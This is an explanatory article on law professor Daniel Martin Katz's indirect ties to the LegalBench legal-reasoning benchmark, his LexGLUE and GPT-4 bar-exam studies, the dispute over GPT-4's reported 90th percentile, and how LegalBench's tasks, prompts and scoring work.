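# Daniel Martin Katz and the LegalBench legal reasoning benchmark

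## Katz's connection to LegalBench

Daniel Martin Katz is a law professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law and a co-founder of 273 Ventures, a legal AI company. Lawyers know him best for "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam", a 2023 paper on how OpenAI's model GPT-4 did on the exam people must pass to become lawyers in much of the United States. LegalBench is a set of 162 tests of how well large language models reason about law. A large language model, or "model" for short, is a program trained on a large amount of text that writes text in response to a prompt. Neel Guha of Stanford University led the project and published it in August 2023 with 39 co-authors.

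Katz is not one of LegalBench's authors, and there is no record of him helping to build it. His connection is indirect. LegalBench cites four papers he co-wrote, one of its authors also worked on the bar-exam paper, and the legal technology company Casetext helped with both projects.

### Benchmarks, fine-tuning and prompting

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed scoring that researchers use to compare models. LegalBench consists of tasks, each a dataset of inputs and correct outputs that tests one legal skill. The project's site, LegalBench's *A collaboratively built large language model benchmark for legal reasoning*, gives the example of hearsay, which is roughly an out-of-court statement that someone offers in court to prove that what it asserts is true. Each input in this task describes a piece of evidence, and the correct output is "Yes" or "No". Researchers count how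 often the model answers correctly.

Researchers can prepare a model for such a test in two ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further on many labelled examples of the task, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Older language models such as Google's BERT need fine-tuning before they are of much use on a legal task. Few-shot prompting leaves the model unchanged. The researcher writes an instruction, followed by a handful of solved examples and the new case, and reads what the model writes next. A prompt with no solved examples is called zero-shot. In *LegalBench*, Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) put between zero and eight examples in each prompt, depending on how long the texts were and how many examples they had.

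Labelling legal text is expensive because it takes people with legal training. Guha and colleagues quote an estimate of $2 million for CUAD, an earlier collection of about 500 labelled contracts. A few-shot test needs only enough solved cases to score the model on, not a large training set. One lawyer can therefore build a task alone, which is why LegalBench has so many authors.

### The authorship record

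LegalBench began when Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) published 44 starter tasks, tested five models on them and asked the legal and computer science communities to contribute more. Anyone with relevant expertise could submit a task. It could have as few as 50 examples, and the organisers estimated that any legal professional could create one in a matter of hours. They also offered contributors the prospect of co-authorship, as they hoped to write a paper "together with all task contributors" once the collection had grown.

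Guha and colleagues kept to this in the 2023 paper, writing that the people who contributed tasks are its authors. Katz's absence from the author list is therefore much stronger evidence that he did not contribute than it would be for an ordinary paper, where someone can supply data and receive only an acknowledgement. The version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, lists the same 40 people. A copy of the project's site from August 2026 still lists 162 tasks and 40 contributors, without Katz.

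Any later contribution by Katz should also have left a record. Under LegalBench's instructions for new contributors, people who add tasks will be invited to join future papers on those tasks. Under the call for a successor, LegalBench 2, people who provide task data will be credited as co-authors, but those who offer only an idea for a task are not promised co-authorship.

LegalBench could in principle include Katz's data without his name being on the paper. Guha and colleagues made many of the tasks by reworking published datasets, and this reuse did not make the datasets' creators authors of the paper. For instance, Dan Hendrycks led the work on CUAD, which supplied the material for 38 tasks, but he is not one of the paper's 40 authors. However, the project's site lists nine earlier papers for users to cite, which it describes as covering all of LegalBench's sources, and Katz is not an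 author of any of them.

Katz is also missing from the acknowledgements of the 2023 paper, where Guha and colleagues thank 35 people by name for feedback. His absence doesn't rule out informal advice. The team presented early versions at several events, including the 2023 conference of CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, and thanks the attendees as a group. Katz spoke at CodeX's FutureLaw conference that year, very probably the same event. He may have heard the presentation and even asked a question, but that would not make him a contributor. The paper's short account of how the team checked submitted tasks for legal correctness doesn't name the people who did the checking. Still, a list of 35 names would probably have included an outside expert whose advice had made a difference.

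Katz's own publication lists are weaker evidence. The CV he released in March 2024 does not list LegalBench, but it covers only "selected" publications and also omits a survey of legal language processing that he co-wrote in February 2023. The list on his faculty page, Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Daniel Martin Katz*, is more useful. A copy from March 2026 includes that survey and other unpublished projects, but not LegalBench. Katz also directs a centre for legal technology at a law school in Hamburg, but its profile of him, Bucerius Law School's *Prof. Dr. Daniel Katz*, lists only five publications, so an omission there means almost nothing.

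### Gao, Arredondo and Casetext

Shang Gao is the third of four authors on "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" and one of 40 on LegalBench, with Casetext as Gao's affiliation. None of the other 39 appears among Katz's co-authors on the Chicago-Kent list. Guha and colleagues thank 35 people for feedback, including Pablo Arredondo, the fourth author of the bar-exam paper. They also thank Casetext "for assistance with evaluating GPT-4" but don't describe the assistance there.

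None of this came about through Katz. Gao and Arredondo had their own reasons to be interested in a legal benchmark, and there is no sign that either acted for him.

The overlap matters more for a reader who wants to treat GPT-4's bar-exam result and its LegalBench scores as separate evidence, since the same company helped produce both. Katz was frank about the commercial side of the bar-exam work. In the slides for a talk, *Generative A.I. + Law*, Katz (2023) wrote that he had his own company and had worked with Casetext on the paper, "so perhaps we are not 100% neutral".

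The worry is smaller for LegalBench. GPT-4 was one of 20 models in the study, and Guha and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, apart from some format changes and added instructions for Anthropic's Claude. They scored most tasks by checking the model's answer against a fixed key, so anyone helping with the study had little room to bias a score, though there was more room on the tasks that a person graded by hand.

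Katz's other ties to the project are common in a small field. LegalBench has authors from CodeX, where Katz is an external affiliate. Roland Vogl, who was also thanked for feedback, edited a 2021 handbook that includes a chapter Katz co-wrote. These ties mean that Katz probably knows some of the people involved, but they are not evidence that he worked on LegalBench.

### What LegalBench's authors cite from Katz

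Guha and colleagues cite four works of which Katz is an author:

- *LexGLUE* (2022), by Ilias Chalkidis, Katz and five others, a benchmark for models that process English legal text.
- *LeXFiles and LegalLAMA* (2023), by Chalkidis, Katz and three others, a body of English-language legal texts from several legal systems, with a test of what models know about law.
- *Natural Language Processing in the Legal Domain* (2023), the survey missing from Katz's CV, which he wrote with Dirk Hartung and three others and which covers more than 600 papers.
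- "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" (2023), by Katz, Michael Bommarito, Gao and Arredondo.

Guha and colleagues cited LexGLUE in their 2022 call for LegalBench as an example of earlier legal testing, which covered models that need a great deal of labelled data and cannot be steered with plain instructions. The 2023 paper again gives it as an example, saying that most legal benchmarks have models learn each task by fine-tuning and so cannot measure the ability that excites lawyers in newer models, which is to take on many different jobs from a few examples. LexGLUE suited the models that most researchers in legal language processing were then comparing, but the LegalBench team wanted to test another kind. They also mention LexGLUE among the benchmarks that kept costs down by using existing labels.

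Guha and colleagues rely less on the survey and on *LeXFiles and LegalLAMA*. They cite the survey for the general remark that researchers have studied legal language models in various ways. They cite *LeXFiles and LegalLAMA* on whether models benefit from law-specific training data, and again in a list of non-English and multilingual datasets, although its texts are in English.

The LegalBench team cites the bar-exam paper more often. They use it as an example of testing models with professional exams, which they think does not always reflect how lawyers would use a model. They also cite it as a precedent when explaining their own grading.

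One such passage concerns grading by hand. Some LegalBench tasks ask the model to explain how a legal rule applies to a set of facts. These free-text explanations cannot be scored with an answer key, so a person with legal training graded them using a written guide. Guha and colleagues defend this method as consistent with earlier studies of legal writing by models, and cite two papers, including the bar-exam paper.

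The other passage is about what the grader should look for. An explanation can be free of error and still be poor legal work. Suppose Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike, and the question is whether the Uniform Commercial Code, the US statute on sales of goods, governs the contract. A model might repeat the facts, repeat the rule and conclude that the Code applies. All of that is true, but it doesn't connect the rule to the facts by explaining that the Code applies because a bike is a good. Guha and colleagues cite the bar-exam paper when they note that lawyers often find such "conclusory" answers unsatisfactory, and they score explanations twice, for correctness and for whether they contain analysis. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 58.5% for correctness but 44.2% for analysis.

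These citations show that Guha and colleagues knew Katz's bar-exam paper and regarded it as a respectable precedent for grading legal answers by hand, but they probably would have graded the same way without it. Both passages also cite "ChatGPT Goes to Law School", whose lead author, Jonathan Choi, is one of LegalBench's 40 authors, so the team had its own source for the same ideas. Law professors have also long marked students down for stating a conclusion without the reasoning.

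Katz has made no known public statement about LegalBench, though his late-2023 talk "Generative A.I. + Law: A Year in Review" would have been a natural occasion for one.

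## Katz's own tests of legal language models

Katz co-wrote two kinds of test before LegalBench appeared. In LexGLUE, models train on thousands of labelled examples and then sort legal texts into fixed categories. In the bar-exam studies, models answer exam questions without seeing any solved examples.

### LexGLUE

Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021), in *LexGLUE*, wanted a standard test for a field where papers on the same task often measured success differently. They also complained that legal technology companies put out many press releases about high-performing systems, with almost no independent evaluation. Their benchmark, which they presented at a conference in 2022, has seven tasks in English:

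- ECtHR A and B: read the facts of a case at the European Court of Human Rights and predict which articles of the human rights convention the state violated (A) or allegedly violated (B).
- SCOTUS: sort US Supreme Court opinions into 14 areas, such as criminal procedure.
- EUR-LEX: tag EU laws with any of 100 subject labels.
- LEDGAR: pick the main topic of a contract clause from 100 options.
- UNFAIR-ToS: find sentences in online terms of service that may breach EU consumer law, and say which of eight kinds of unfair term they contain.
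- CaseHOLD: read a passage from a court decision that cites an earlier case, and choose the correct summary of the earlier ruling from five.

The team fine-tuned seven existing models, including BERT, separately on each task, using between 5,000 and 60,000 labelled examples. They trained on older documents and tested on newer ones, except in CaseHOLD, which has no dates.

They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (P, the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall (R, the share of the right labels that the model finds) as 2PR/(P + R). It is usually written as a percentage. Micro-F1 pools all the labels in a task. Macro-F1 averages the labels' separate F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

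Legal-BERT and CaseLaw-BERT, which were trained on legal text from the start, did best, with average micro-F1 scores of 79.8 and 79.4. The general-purpose models averaged between 77.8 and 78.5. The legal models' advantage was clearest on SCOTUS and CaseHOLD, which both draw on US case law.

Chalkidis and colleagues also tried a much older method that looks only at which words and short phrases a text contains. It scored 87.0 on LEDGAR, about a point below Legal-BERT, and beat every general-purpose model on SCOTUS. On CaseHOLD it scored 22.4, where guessing would score about 20. Several of the tasks therefore seem to depend mostly on recognising a text's subject from its vocabulary, which is useful but isn't much of a test of legal reasoning. The benchmark has no human scores, so it's hard to say how a lawyer would compare.

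### ChatGPT on LexGLUE

In spring 2023 LexGLUE's lead author tested ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on the benchmark. Chalkidis (2023), in *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon, but has a Long Way*, rewrote up to 1,000 test cases from each task as written instructions, with the possible labels listed in the prompt. If ChatGPT's reply did not contain any of the labels word for word, a program assigned the label closest in meaning. The table compares ChatGPT's zero-shot micro-F1 scores with those of the fine-tuned Legal-BERT.

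| Task | Legal-BERT, fine-tuned | ChatGPT, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ECtHR A | 70.0 | 55.3 |
| ECtHR B | 80.4 | 62.8 |
| SCOTUS | 76.4 | 43.8 |
| EUR-LEX | 72.1 | 32.5 |
| LEDGAR | 88.2 | 70.1 |
| UNFAIR-ToS | 96.0 | 41.4 |
| CaseHOLD | 75.3 | 59.3 |
| Average | 78.9 | 49.0 |

The averages are harmonic means, which low scores pull down. Ordinary averages would be 79.8 and 52.2, still a very large gap.

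Adding solved examples to the prompt did not reliably close the gap. With eight examples, ChatGPT's score rose to 64.7 on UNFAIR-ToS but fell to 24.8 on EUR-LEX and 62.1 on LEDGAR. Chalkidis suspects that ChatGPT favoured the labels it had seen, since eight examples can show only a few of the 100 labels in each of the latter two tasks.

The comparison puts ChatGPT at a disadvantage, because Legal-BERT had trained on thousands of examples of how each dataset's creators apply their labels. Still, the result shows that the ranking of models depends heavily on the test. Legal-BERT is tiny compared with ChatGPT and cannot write an exam essay at all, yet it was far better at sorting legal documents. The result doesn't show a model passing the bar exam and then failing at legal tasks, because Katz's team put ChatGPT well below the passing mark.

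### GPT-3.5 and the multiple-choice questions

The National Conference of Bar Examiners writes the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes 12 hours over two days and has three parts. The multiple-choice part has 200 questions and is worth 200 of the 400 points. Six essays are worth 120. The remaining 80 points come from two performance tests, in which candidates do a legal task, such as writing a memo, using a file of documents and a small library of legal sources. Candidates generally don't need a minimum score on each part, so a strong score on one can make up for a weak score on another. The passing mark is between 260 and 273, depending on the state.

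In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), Bommarito and Katz tested GPT-3.5 on only the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. They bought an official practice exam and gave the model each question with its four possible answers. They ran 107 sample exams, trying seven styles of prompt and several settings. The prompt style that worked best asked the model to rank its top three answers.

With the best prompt and settings, GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of the questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, and human candidates averaged 68%. The model nearly matched the human average on evidence (63% against 65%) but was far behind on criminal law (35% against 71%). The right answer was among its first two choices 71% of the time. Bommarito and Katz took this as a sign that the model had often learned the relevant law and that the exam's deliberately confusing wording partly explained its errors.

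They also tried fine-tuning, which had worked well on LexGLUE, but training GPT-3.5 on 200 practice questions made it perform worse. They forecast that a model might pass the exam within 18 months, and one did in less than three.

### GPT-4 and the full exam

OpenAI gave the team early access to GPT-4, and they released a draft of their results in March 2023, when the model launched. The final version, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), reports GPT-4's zero-shot performance on all three parts of the exam.

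With any public exam, test questions or answers may be in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI checked and reported that the team's questions were not in GPT-4's training data. Outsiders could not repeat the check because OpenAI has not released the data.

For the multiple-choice part, the researchers used a full practice exam, ran each combination of prompt and settings three times, and scored the answers automatically. GPT-4 averaged 75.7%, compared with 49.2% for ChatGPT and 68% for human candidates. It scored highest on contracts (88.1%) and lowest on civil procedure (61.1%), and it scored below the human average on torts and constitutional law. The team converted GPT-4's result to 157 points out of 200.

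The essays came from the July 2022 exam. The researchers made the task slightly easier by giving GPT-4 one sub-question at a time, lightly reworded as a full sentence, because both models wrote more detailed answers that way. Two of the paper's authors, a tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, agreed on scores after comparing the answers with "representative good answers" that real candidates wrote and state bars published. As a check, they showed samples to other people, who rated them as high or higher.

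GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the essays, where 4 is generally a passing score, and ChatGPT averaged 3.0. Legal detail often accounted for the gap. For example, one question concerned the federal rule on expert testimony, which sets four conditions for admitting it. GPT-4 identified all four, while ChatGPT missed one and discussed a rule that the question didn't raise.

Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to have more trouble on the performance tests, because candidates must work only from the materials provided, even where these contradict real law. One task was a memo about annulling a marriage, and the other concerned criminal law and legal ethics. They were surprised that GPT-4 again averaged 4.2 out of 6.

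The points for the written parts match a simple proportion: 4.2/6 of 120 is 84, and 4.2/6 of 80 is 56. The total is then

157 + 84 + 56 = 297.

GPT-4's total of 297 was 24 points above the highest passing mark, Arizona's 273. ChatGPT's total was 213. GPT-4 earned 157 points on the multiple-choice part, so it needed only 113 more to reach 270, the most common passing mark. If points on the written parts are proportional to the graders' marks, that requires an average mark of about 3.4 out of 6. GPT-4 would have fallen short of 270 only if the graders had marked its written answers about 0.8 too high on average.

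GPT-4 made serious mistakes. It struggled to work out who should receive the assets of an invalid trust set up in a will. It gave the wrong answer on diversity jurisdiction, the power of federal courts to hear disputes between citizens of different states, in a case where another party had to join the lawsuit. In a property question, it misidentified a future interest (a right to own something later) and misapplied the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long an owner can control what happens to property. Katz and colleagues point out that law students also struggle with several of these topics, especially the rule against perpetuities.

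### The 90th-percentile claim

The claim that GPT-4 beat 90% of human candidates is separate from its score of 297. OpenAI made the claim prominent by stating on its website and in its technical report that GPT-4 scored around the top 10%, without explaining how it calculated this. Katz's team played a smaller part. Their draft focused on the score, but they said in a footnote that GPT-4's result was "approaching the 90th percentile" according to a chart from a recent exam. Casetext was less careful, announcing in a post on JD Supra that GPT-4 "scored in the 90th percentile".

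The bar examiners do not publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam, so any figure depends on the comparison group. Eric Martínez, then a PhD student at MIT, traced the likely source of GPT-4's reported percentile to a chart from Illinois's February 2019 exam. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Martínez compared GPT-4 with other groups. He used the total OpenAI reported, 298, but the extra point over Katz's total makes little difference.

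| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from another Illinois chart, so they are fairly reliable, although Illinois was then using its own, similar exam. The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and estimated its centre and width from published averages, score distributions and pass rates. To compare GPT-4 only with people who passed, he removed scores below 270. His abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of this group, but his detailed results give the 45th. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a later study of models on bar-exam questions, repeats the 68th and 45th percentile figures.

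The 15th percentile for writing is the least certain number. Martínez calculated it by removing all written scores below 135, which assumes that anyone who fell short on one part failed the whole exam. He admits this is implausible but expects the errors to balance out across the two halves of the exam. GPT-4's written score was 140, just above the cutoff, so selecting the group differently could change the figure considerably.

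Martínez also disputes the written score. Official graders follow detailed guidelines for each question, train for the job and practise on a shared set of 30 essays until their marks agree. Katz's graders reported no such guidelines or training, and they knew they were marking a model's work. Nobody knows what marks the "good answers" had received, so matching one doesn't correspond to a particular score. If GPT-4's written score were just nine points lower, it would fall from the 48th to the 31st percentile of July candidates for writing.

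The rest of the result held up well. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure. He also accepts that only very large errors in the essay grades would change the conclusion that GPT-4 passed. However, the multiple-choice score depended on the prompt, falling to 70.9% with a bare instruction to answer the question and rising to 79.5% with solved examples and a more detailed prompt.

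Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th-percentile finding despite the criticism, Reuters reported in *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set back law students' learning. Neither reason addresses the main objection, that a group made up mostly of people who had already failed does not represent candidates in general. The 68th percentile is a better estimate. Katz and Bommarito also promised to clear up "points of confusion" in the final paper. Its main text gives no overall percentile, and its references include Martínez's study.

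### What Katz thinks the exam shows

Katz has made more modest claims about the exam than some of the publicity did. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from his university, Illinois Tech, presented the result as proof that AI can perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". Katz treats the exam as a way to see what models can do, and notes that some legal tasks are easier than the exam and others harder. "I don't even really care about the bar exam, per se," he said in Wilkins's *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters*. He valued it because it made the progress of these models clear to people.

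In *ChatGPT can almost pass bar exam, but AI won't replace lawyers*, an Illinois Tech interview about the earlier GPT-3.5 study, Katz compared such models to the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis and said lawyers can use them but must still take responsibility for the result. The GPT-4 paper also recommends human oversight for the foreseeable future, because the model may invent sources, misread facts or fail to follow ethical requirements.

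Katz's later admission that the team was perhaps not fully neutral matters most for the essays, which the authors scored using their own judgement. Two of the four authors worked for Casetext, and LawNext (2023) reported that the company's new legal assistant, CoCounsel, ran on GPT-4. The team did publish all the essay answers with their grades so that readers could judge for themselves.

The final paper also cites LegalBench, which came out after the draft. Katz and colleagues cite it in their conclusion to support a remark that more research is needed on turning the abilities of models like GPT-4 into safe and efficient applications, but they do not comment on the benchmark itself.

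## How LegalBench measures legal reasoning

LegalBench tests the parts of legal reasoning separately. Its designers divided them up using IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion), a method for analysing legal problems that American law schools teach. A bar-exam essay, by comparison, gets one mark for the whole answer, so a low mark doesn't show which part of the reasoning failed.

Guha and colleagues explain the method with an invented lawsuit. Amy sues a company, BusinessMart, in federal court on the basis of diversity jurisdiction, so it matters which state the company belongs to. BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. A lawyer would take four steps:

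1. Issue: where is BusinessMart's principal place of business?
2. Rule: in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that it is the place from which a company's senior officers direct and control the business.
3. Application: BusinessMart's chief executive and board members are senior officers, and they work in California.
4. Conclusion: the principal place of business is California.

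Lawyers also do a lot of work that doesn't fit this pattern, such as reading contracts and following a judge's argument, so the team added two more types of reasoning, interpretation and rhetorical understanding.

### The six types of task

- **Issue-spotting:** the model decides whether some facts raise a particular legal question. In one task it reads posts from an online legal advice forum and says whether they concern public benefits. One person who receives social services asks why officials want a year of bank records, and the correct answer is "Yes".
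- **Rule-recall:** the model states a rule from memory. One question asks for the four requirements for a class action in federal court (numerosity, commonality, typicality and adequacy).
- **Rule-conclusion:** the prompt supplies both the rule and the facts, and the model gives only the outcome. For Alice's sale of her bike to Bob, the prompt explains that the Uniform Commercial Code covers sales of goods, while the common law covers contracts for services and real estate. The correct answer is the Code.
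- **Rule-application:** the model gets the same cases as in rule-conclusion but has to explain how the rule leads to the outcome.
- **Interpretation:** the model reads a legal text and answers a question about it. One contract clause lets a party enter an information system at any time and download its data. The model has to say whether this is a right to audit the other party, and it is.
- **Rhetorical-understanding:** the model identifies what a passage of legal argument is doing. In one task it says whether a sentence from a court opinion defines a term.

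Guha and colleagues use the bike sale to illustrate their two scores for explanations, correctness and analysis:

| Explanation | Correct? | Contains analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| The common law governs the sale, because it governs all goods. | No | No |
| The Code governs the sale, because it governs all goods. | Yes | No |
| The Code governs the sale, because a bike is a good and the Code governs all goods. | Yes | Yes |

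On this example's task, GPT-3.5 chose the right body of law every time and its explanations contained no errors, but only 47.8% of them contained analysis. The gap was wider on personal jurisdiction, which concerns whether a court has power over a particular defendant. There, 68% of the explanations were correct, but only 10% contained analysis.

A model can also reach the right outcome for a wrong reason. In one case, Sophia, from Nebraska, sues Ava, from Washington, for $34,000. Diversity jurisdiction requires the parties to come from different states and the claim to exceed $75,000, so the federal court can't hear the case. GPT-3.5 reached that conclusion and correctly identified the sum as too small, but it also wrote that the parties failed the first requirement *because* they came from different states. The answer counts as a success in rule-conclusion and a failure in rule-application.

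The issue-spotting tasks are easier than the team first intended. Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) planned to check whether a model stated the issue correctly and left out unrelated ones. In the finished forum tasks, the prompt names an area of law and the model answers "Yes" or "No". A program can score these answers, but a lawyer often has to notice the issue without being given the area of law.

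### Where the tasks come from

The 162 tasks draw on 36 sources. Some tasks rework existing datasets such as CUAD, in which models must find the relevant passages in long contracts. The LegalBench team extracted individual clauses from CUAD and made a separate yes-or-no task for each of 38 clause types. In each task, half the clauses are of the type in question and half are of other types.

Other tasks use data that legal scholars had compiled for their own research but never released. The task about sentences that define terms, for example, uses a dataset on how the Supreme Court uses dictionaries. Contributors wrote the remaining tasks for the project. For one, they took sentences from federal appeals court opinions published in 2023 and asked models to name the case that each sentence cited. They chose recent opinions to reduce the risk of contamination, since most models' training data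 probably stopped earlier.

| Type | Tasks | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 17 | 16 on forum posts, 1 on whether a bill affects a company |
| Rule-recall | 5 | Legal rules, case citations, citizenship law, judicial ethics |
| Rule-conclusion and rule-application | 12 | 6 on diversity jurisdiction, 6 on other rules |
| Interpretation | 118 | 38 on CUAD clauses, 34 on merger agreements, 46 others |
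| Rhetorical-understanding | 10 | Court opinions and questions from oral argument |

Rule-conclusion and rule-application use the same 12 tasks, so the total of 162 counts them once. An overview passage in the paper gives slightly different counts that don't add up to 162, including 16 issue-spotting tasks and 119 interpretation tasks. The table here matches the detailed results in the NeurIPS version.

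Most of the tasks are small. Every task has at least 50 cases, and 125 have 500 or fewer, but a few very large ones raise the average to 563. In 112 tasks the model chooses between two answers.

According to LegalBench's site, contributors offered tasks they considered "interesting" or "useful", and a good score means something different for each kind. Sorting contract clauses is useful because clients already pay lawyers to do it. Nobody is likely to need a model for the diversity jurisdiction tasks, which a program generated by varying names, states and sums of money. Guha and colleagues included them because first-year law students should get them all right, so a model's mistakes are informative.

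The tasks also differ in who decided the correct answers. For the forum posts, law students and lawyers voted on the labels in an online game. For a task on whether an insurance policy covers a claim, ordinary people recruited online chose the answers, and the label is "ambiguous" if no answer had a clear majority. That task measures whether a model can predict how lay readers understand a policy, which may differ from what a court would decide.

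### Prompts and scoring

The team's prompts had five solved examples for hearsay, six for the CUAD clauses and one for the merger agreements, whose extracts can run to 700 words. The prompts for the supply-chain tasks had no examples because the company statements were so long. The terms-of-service prompt had nine, one more than the paper's stated maximum.

For tasks with fixed answers, the team cut off the model's output after the first line, so the model had to answer without first working through the problem in writing. In their 2022 trial, Guha and colleagues had found that prompting models to reason step by step improved results substantially, so the 2023 scores probably understate what the models could do. The team describes the scores as a lower bound because better prompts might raise them.

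A program scored most answers by whether they exactly matched the expected label, which penalises models that can't keep to the format. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, averaged 3.9% on issue-spotting, where guessing would give about 50%, because it often produced blanks or random characters. Its score is therefore almost no evidence of its legal ability.

Where a case could have several correct answers, such as the names of all the defendants in a complaint, the team used F1. For most other tasks with fixed answers they used balanced accuracy. If there are k possible answers, n₁ is the number of cases where the first answer is correct and c₁ is the number of those that the model gets right, then

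balanced accuracy = (c₁/n₁ + c₂/n₂ + … + cₖ/nₖ) / k.

Suppose that 90 of 100 forum posts have nothing to do with immigration. A model that always answers "No" has an accuracy of 90%, but its balanced accuracy is (90/90 + 0/10)/2, or 50%.

The guide for grading explanations by hand can be downloaded from the *Getting started* page of Hazy Research, the Stanford lab that hosts the project. An explanation was incorrect if it misstated the rule, the facts or the outcome, or if it contained an error of logic or arithmetic. Incorrect explanations automatically failed on analysis too. The grader read explanations only from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-1, because smaller models can rarely write them. For each of these models, the grader read 30 explanations for each diversity jurisdiction task and all of them for the other rules.

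### The hearsay task

The definition of hearsay involves three questions: was there a statement, did someone make it out of court, and is a party offering it to prove what it asserts? LegalBench's hearsay task leaves out the many exceptions that allow hearsay into evidence.

The contributors wrote five groups of cases, each testing a different part of the rule. The paper reports percentages for each group, which convert to the following numbers of correct answers:

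| Group | Hearsay? | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct that doesn't communicate anything | No | 19 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| Statement made in court | No | 8 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Ordinary spoken hearsay | Yes | 28 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
| Hearsay in writing or gestures | Yes | 4 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Statement not offered for its truth | No | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

GPT-4 got 78 of the 94 cases right, or 83%. It was correct on 41 of the 53 cases that were not hearsay and 37 of the 41 that were, so its balanced accuracy was

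(41/53 + 37/41)/2 = 83.8%.

GPT-3.5 got 32 right in each class, for a balanced accuracy of 69.2%. Balancing makes little difference here because the two classes are similar in size.

GPT-4 struggled with the last group. In one case, the question is whether Gerald was still alive just after Kathryn attacked him, and the evidence is that he said, "I was attacked by Kathryn." This isn't hearsay, because Gerald must have been alive to speak, whether or not he was right about Kathryn. GPT-4 got only 45% of such cases right, about what guessing would score, but missed just one case of ordinary spoken hearsay. It seems often to have treated any out-of-court statement as hearsay, regardless of why the party was offering it. The groups are small, and Guha and colleagues warn against using them for rigorous statistics, but 11 errors in 20 cases is unlikely to be just bad luck for a model that did so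 well elsewhere.

GPT-4's explanations point to the same weakness. The grader found 75.5% of them correct, but only 47.9% contained analysis. In one case, Kelly repeats a witness's remark that Henry was on his phone when his car hit her. GPT-4 correctly called this hearsay and recited each part of the test, but it never explained that Henry being on his phone would help prove he drove negligently.

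### How models scored in 2023

The team tested 20 models between May and August 2023. Three were commercial, and 17 were open models that anyone could download. The open models had at most 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). These 20 models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The table gives average scores for the commercial models and Google's Flan-T5-XXL, the strongest open model overall.

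| Type | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-1 | Flan-T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 82.9 | 60.9 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Rule-recall | 59.2 | 46.3 | 57.7 | 36.0 |
| Rule-conclusion | 89.9 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 63.3 |
| Rule-application: correctness | 82.2 | 58.5 | 61.4 | – |
| Rule-application: analysis | 79.7 | 44.2 | 59.0 | – |
| Interpretation | 75.2 | 72.6 | 67.4 | 64.4 |
| Rhetorical-understanding | 79.4 | 66.7 | 68.9 | 70.7 |

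GPT-4 scored highest on every type of legal reasoning. Flan-T5-XXL, with only 11 billion parameters, beat both GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 on issue-spotting and rhetorical-understanding tasks. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Six of the 12 rule-conclusion tasks test diversity jurisdiction, and they raised GPT-4's average to 89.9. It averaged about 97 on those six and about 83 on the rest. Its lowest score was 57.1 on successor liability, which concerns when a company that buys another's assets also takes on the seller's liabilities. Claude-1 scored 72.7 on the same task.

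Rule-recall was GPT-4's weakest type of legal reasoning, largely because it correctly named the case cited in a sentence only 15.1% of the time. It scored 72% on questions about the content of legal rules. Naming a case from memory is a harsh test, since a lawyer would look the case up.

In the interpretation tasks, all three commercial models averaged at least 88% on the CUAD clauses, which involve yes-or-no questions about short passages. GPT-4 averaged 47.8% on the merger agreements, which involve multiple-choice questions about much longer and denser extracts. One question concerns whether a clause on public health emergencies specifically mentions governments' responses to a pandemic. GPT-4 also scored low when it had many categories to choose from. It scored 43.3% on sorting paragraphs of court opinions into seven functions, such as stating the facts or announcing the decision.

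### The effect of the prompt

Guha and colleagues also ran three small experiments on how much these scores depend on the prompt.

The LegalBench team first tested whether explaining the legal rule to GPT-3.5 worked better than only naming it. The explanation clearly helped on four tasks, including the one about the Uniform Commercial Code. On the others, it made little difference or lowered the score. The team suggest that the model may already have learned some rules well from its training data, and that some cases were too hard for it even when the rule was explained.

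The LegalBench paper also compares the technical instructions that legally trained people used to label the data with a plain-English version. GPT-3.5 did better with plain English on four of five tasks, by as much as 21 percentage points. It did substantially worse with plain English on the fifth, which concerned whether someone may keep confidential information after an agreement ends. Lawyers therefore can't assume that either the most precise wording or the simplest will produce the best answers.

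The last experiment varied only the solved examples. For eight yes-or-no tasks, the researchers drew five random sets of four examples and tested GPT-3.5 and a small open model, Incite-Instruct-7B, with each set. The best and worst sets gave significantly different scores on all eight tasks for Incite-Instruct and on six for GPT-3.5. The gap for Incite-Instruct was more than 20 points on the task of recognising sentences that overrule an earlier case.

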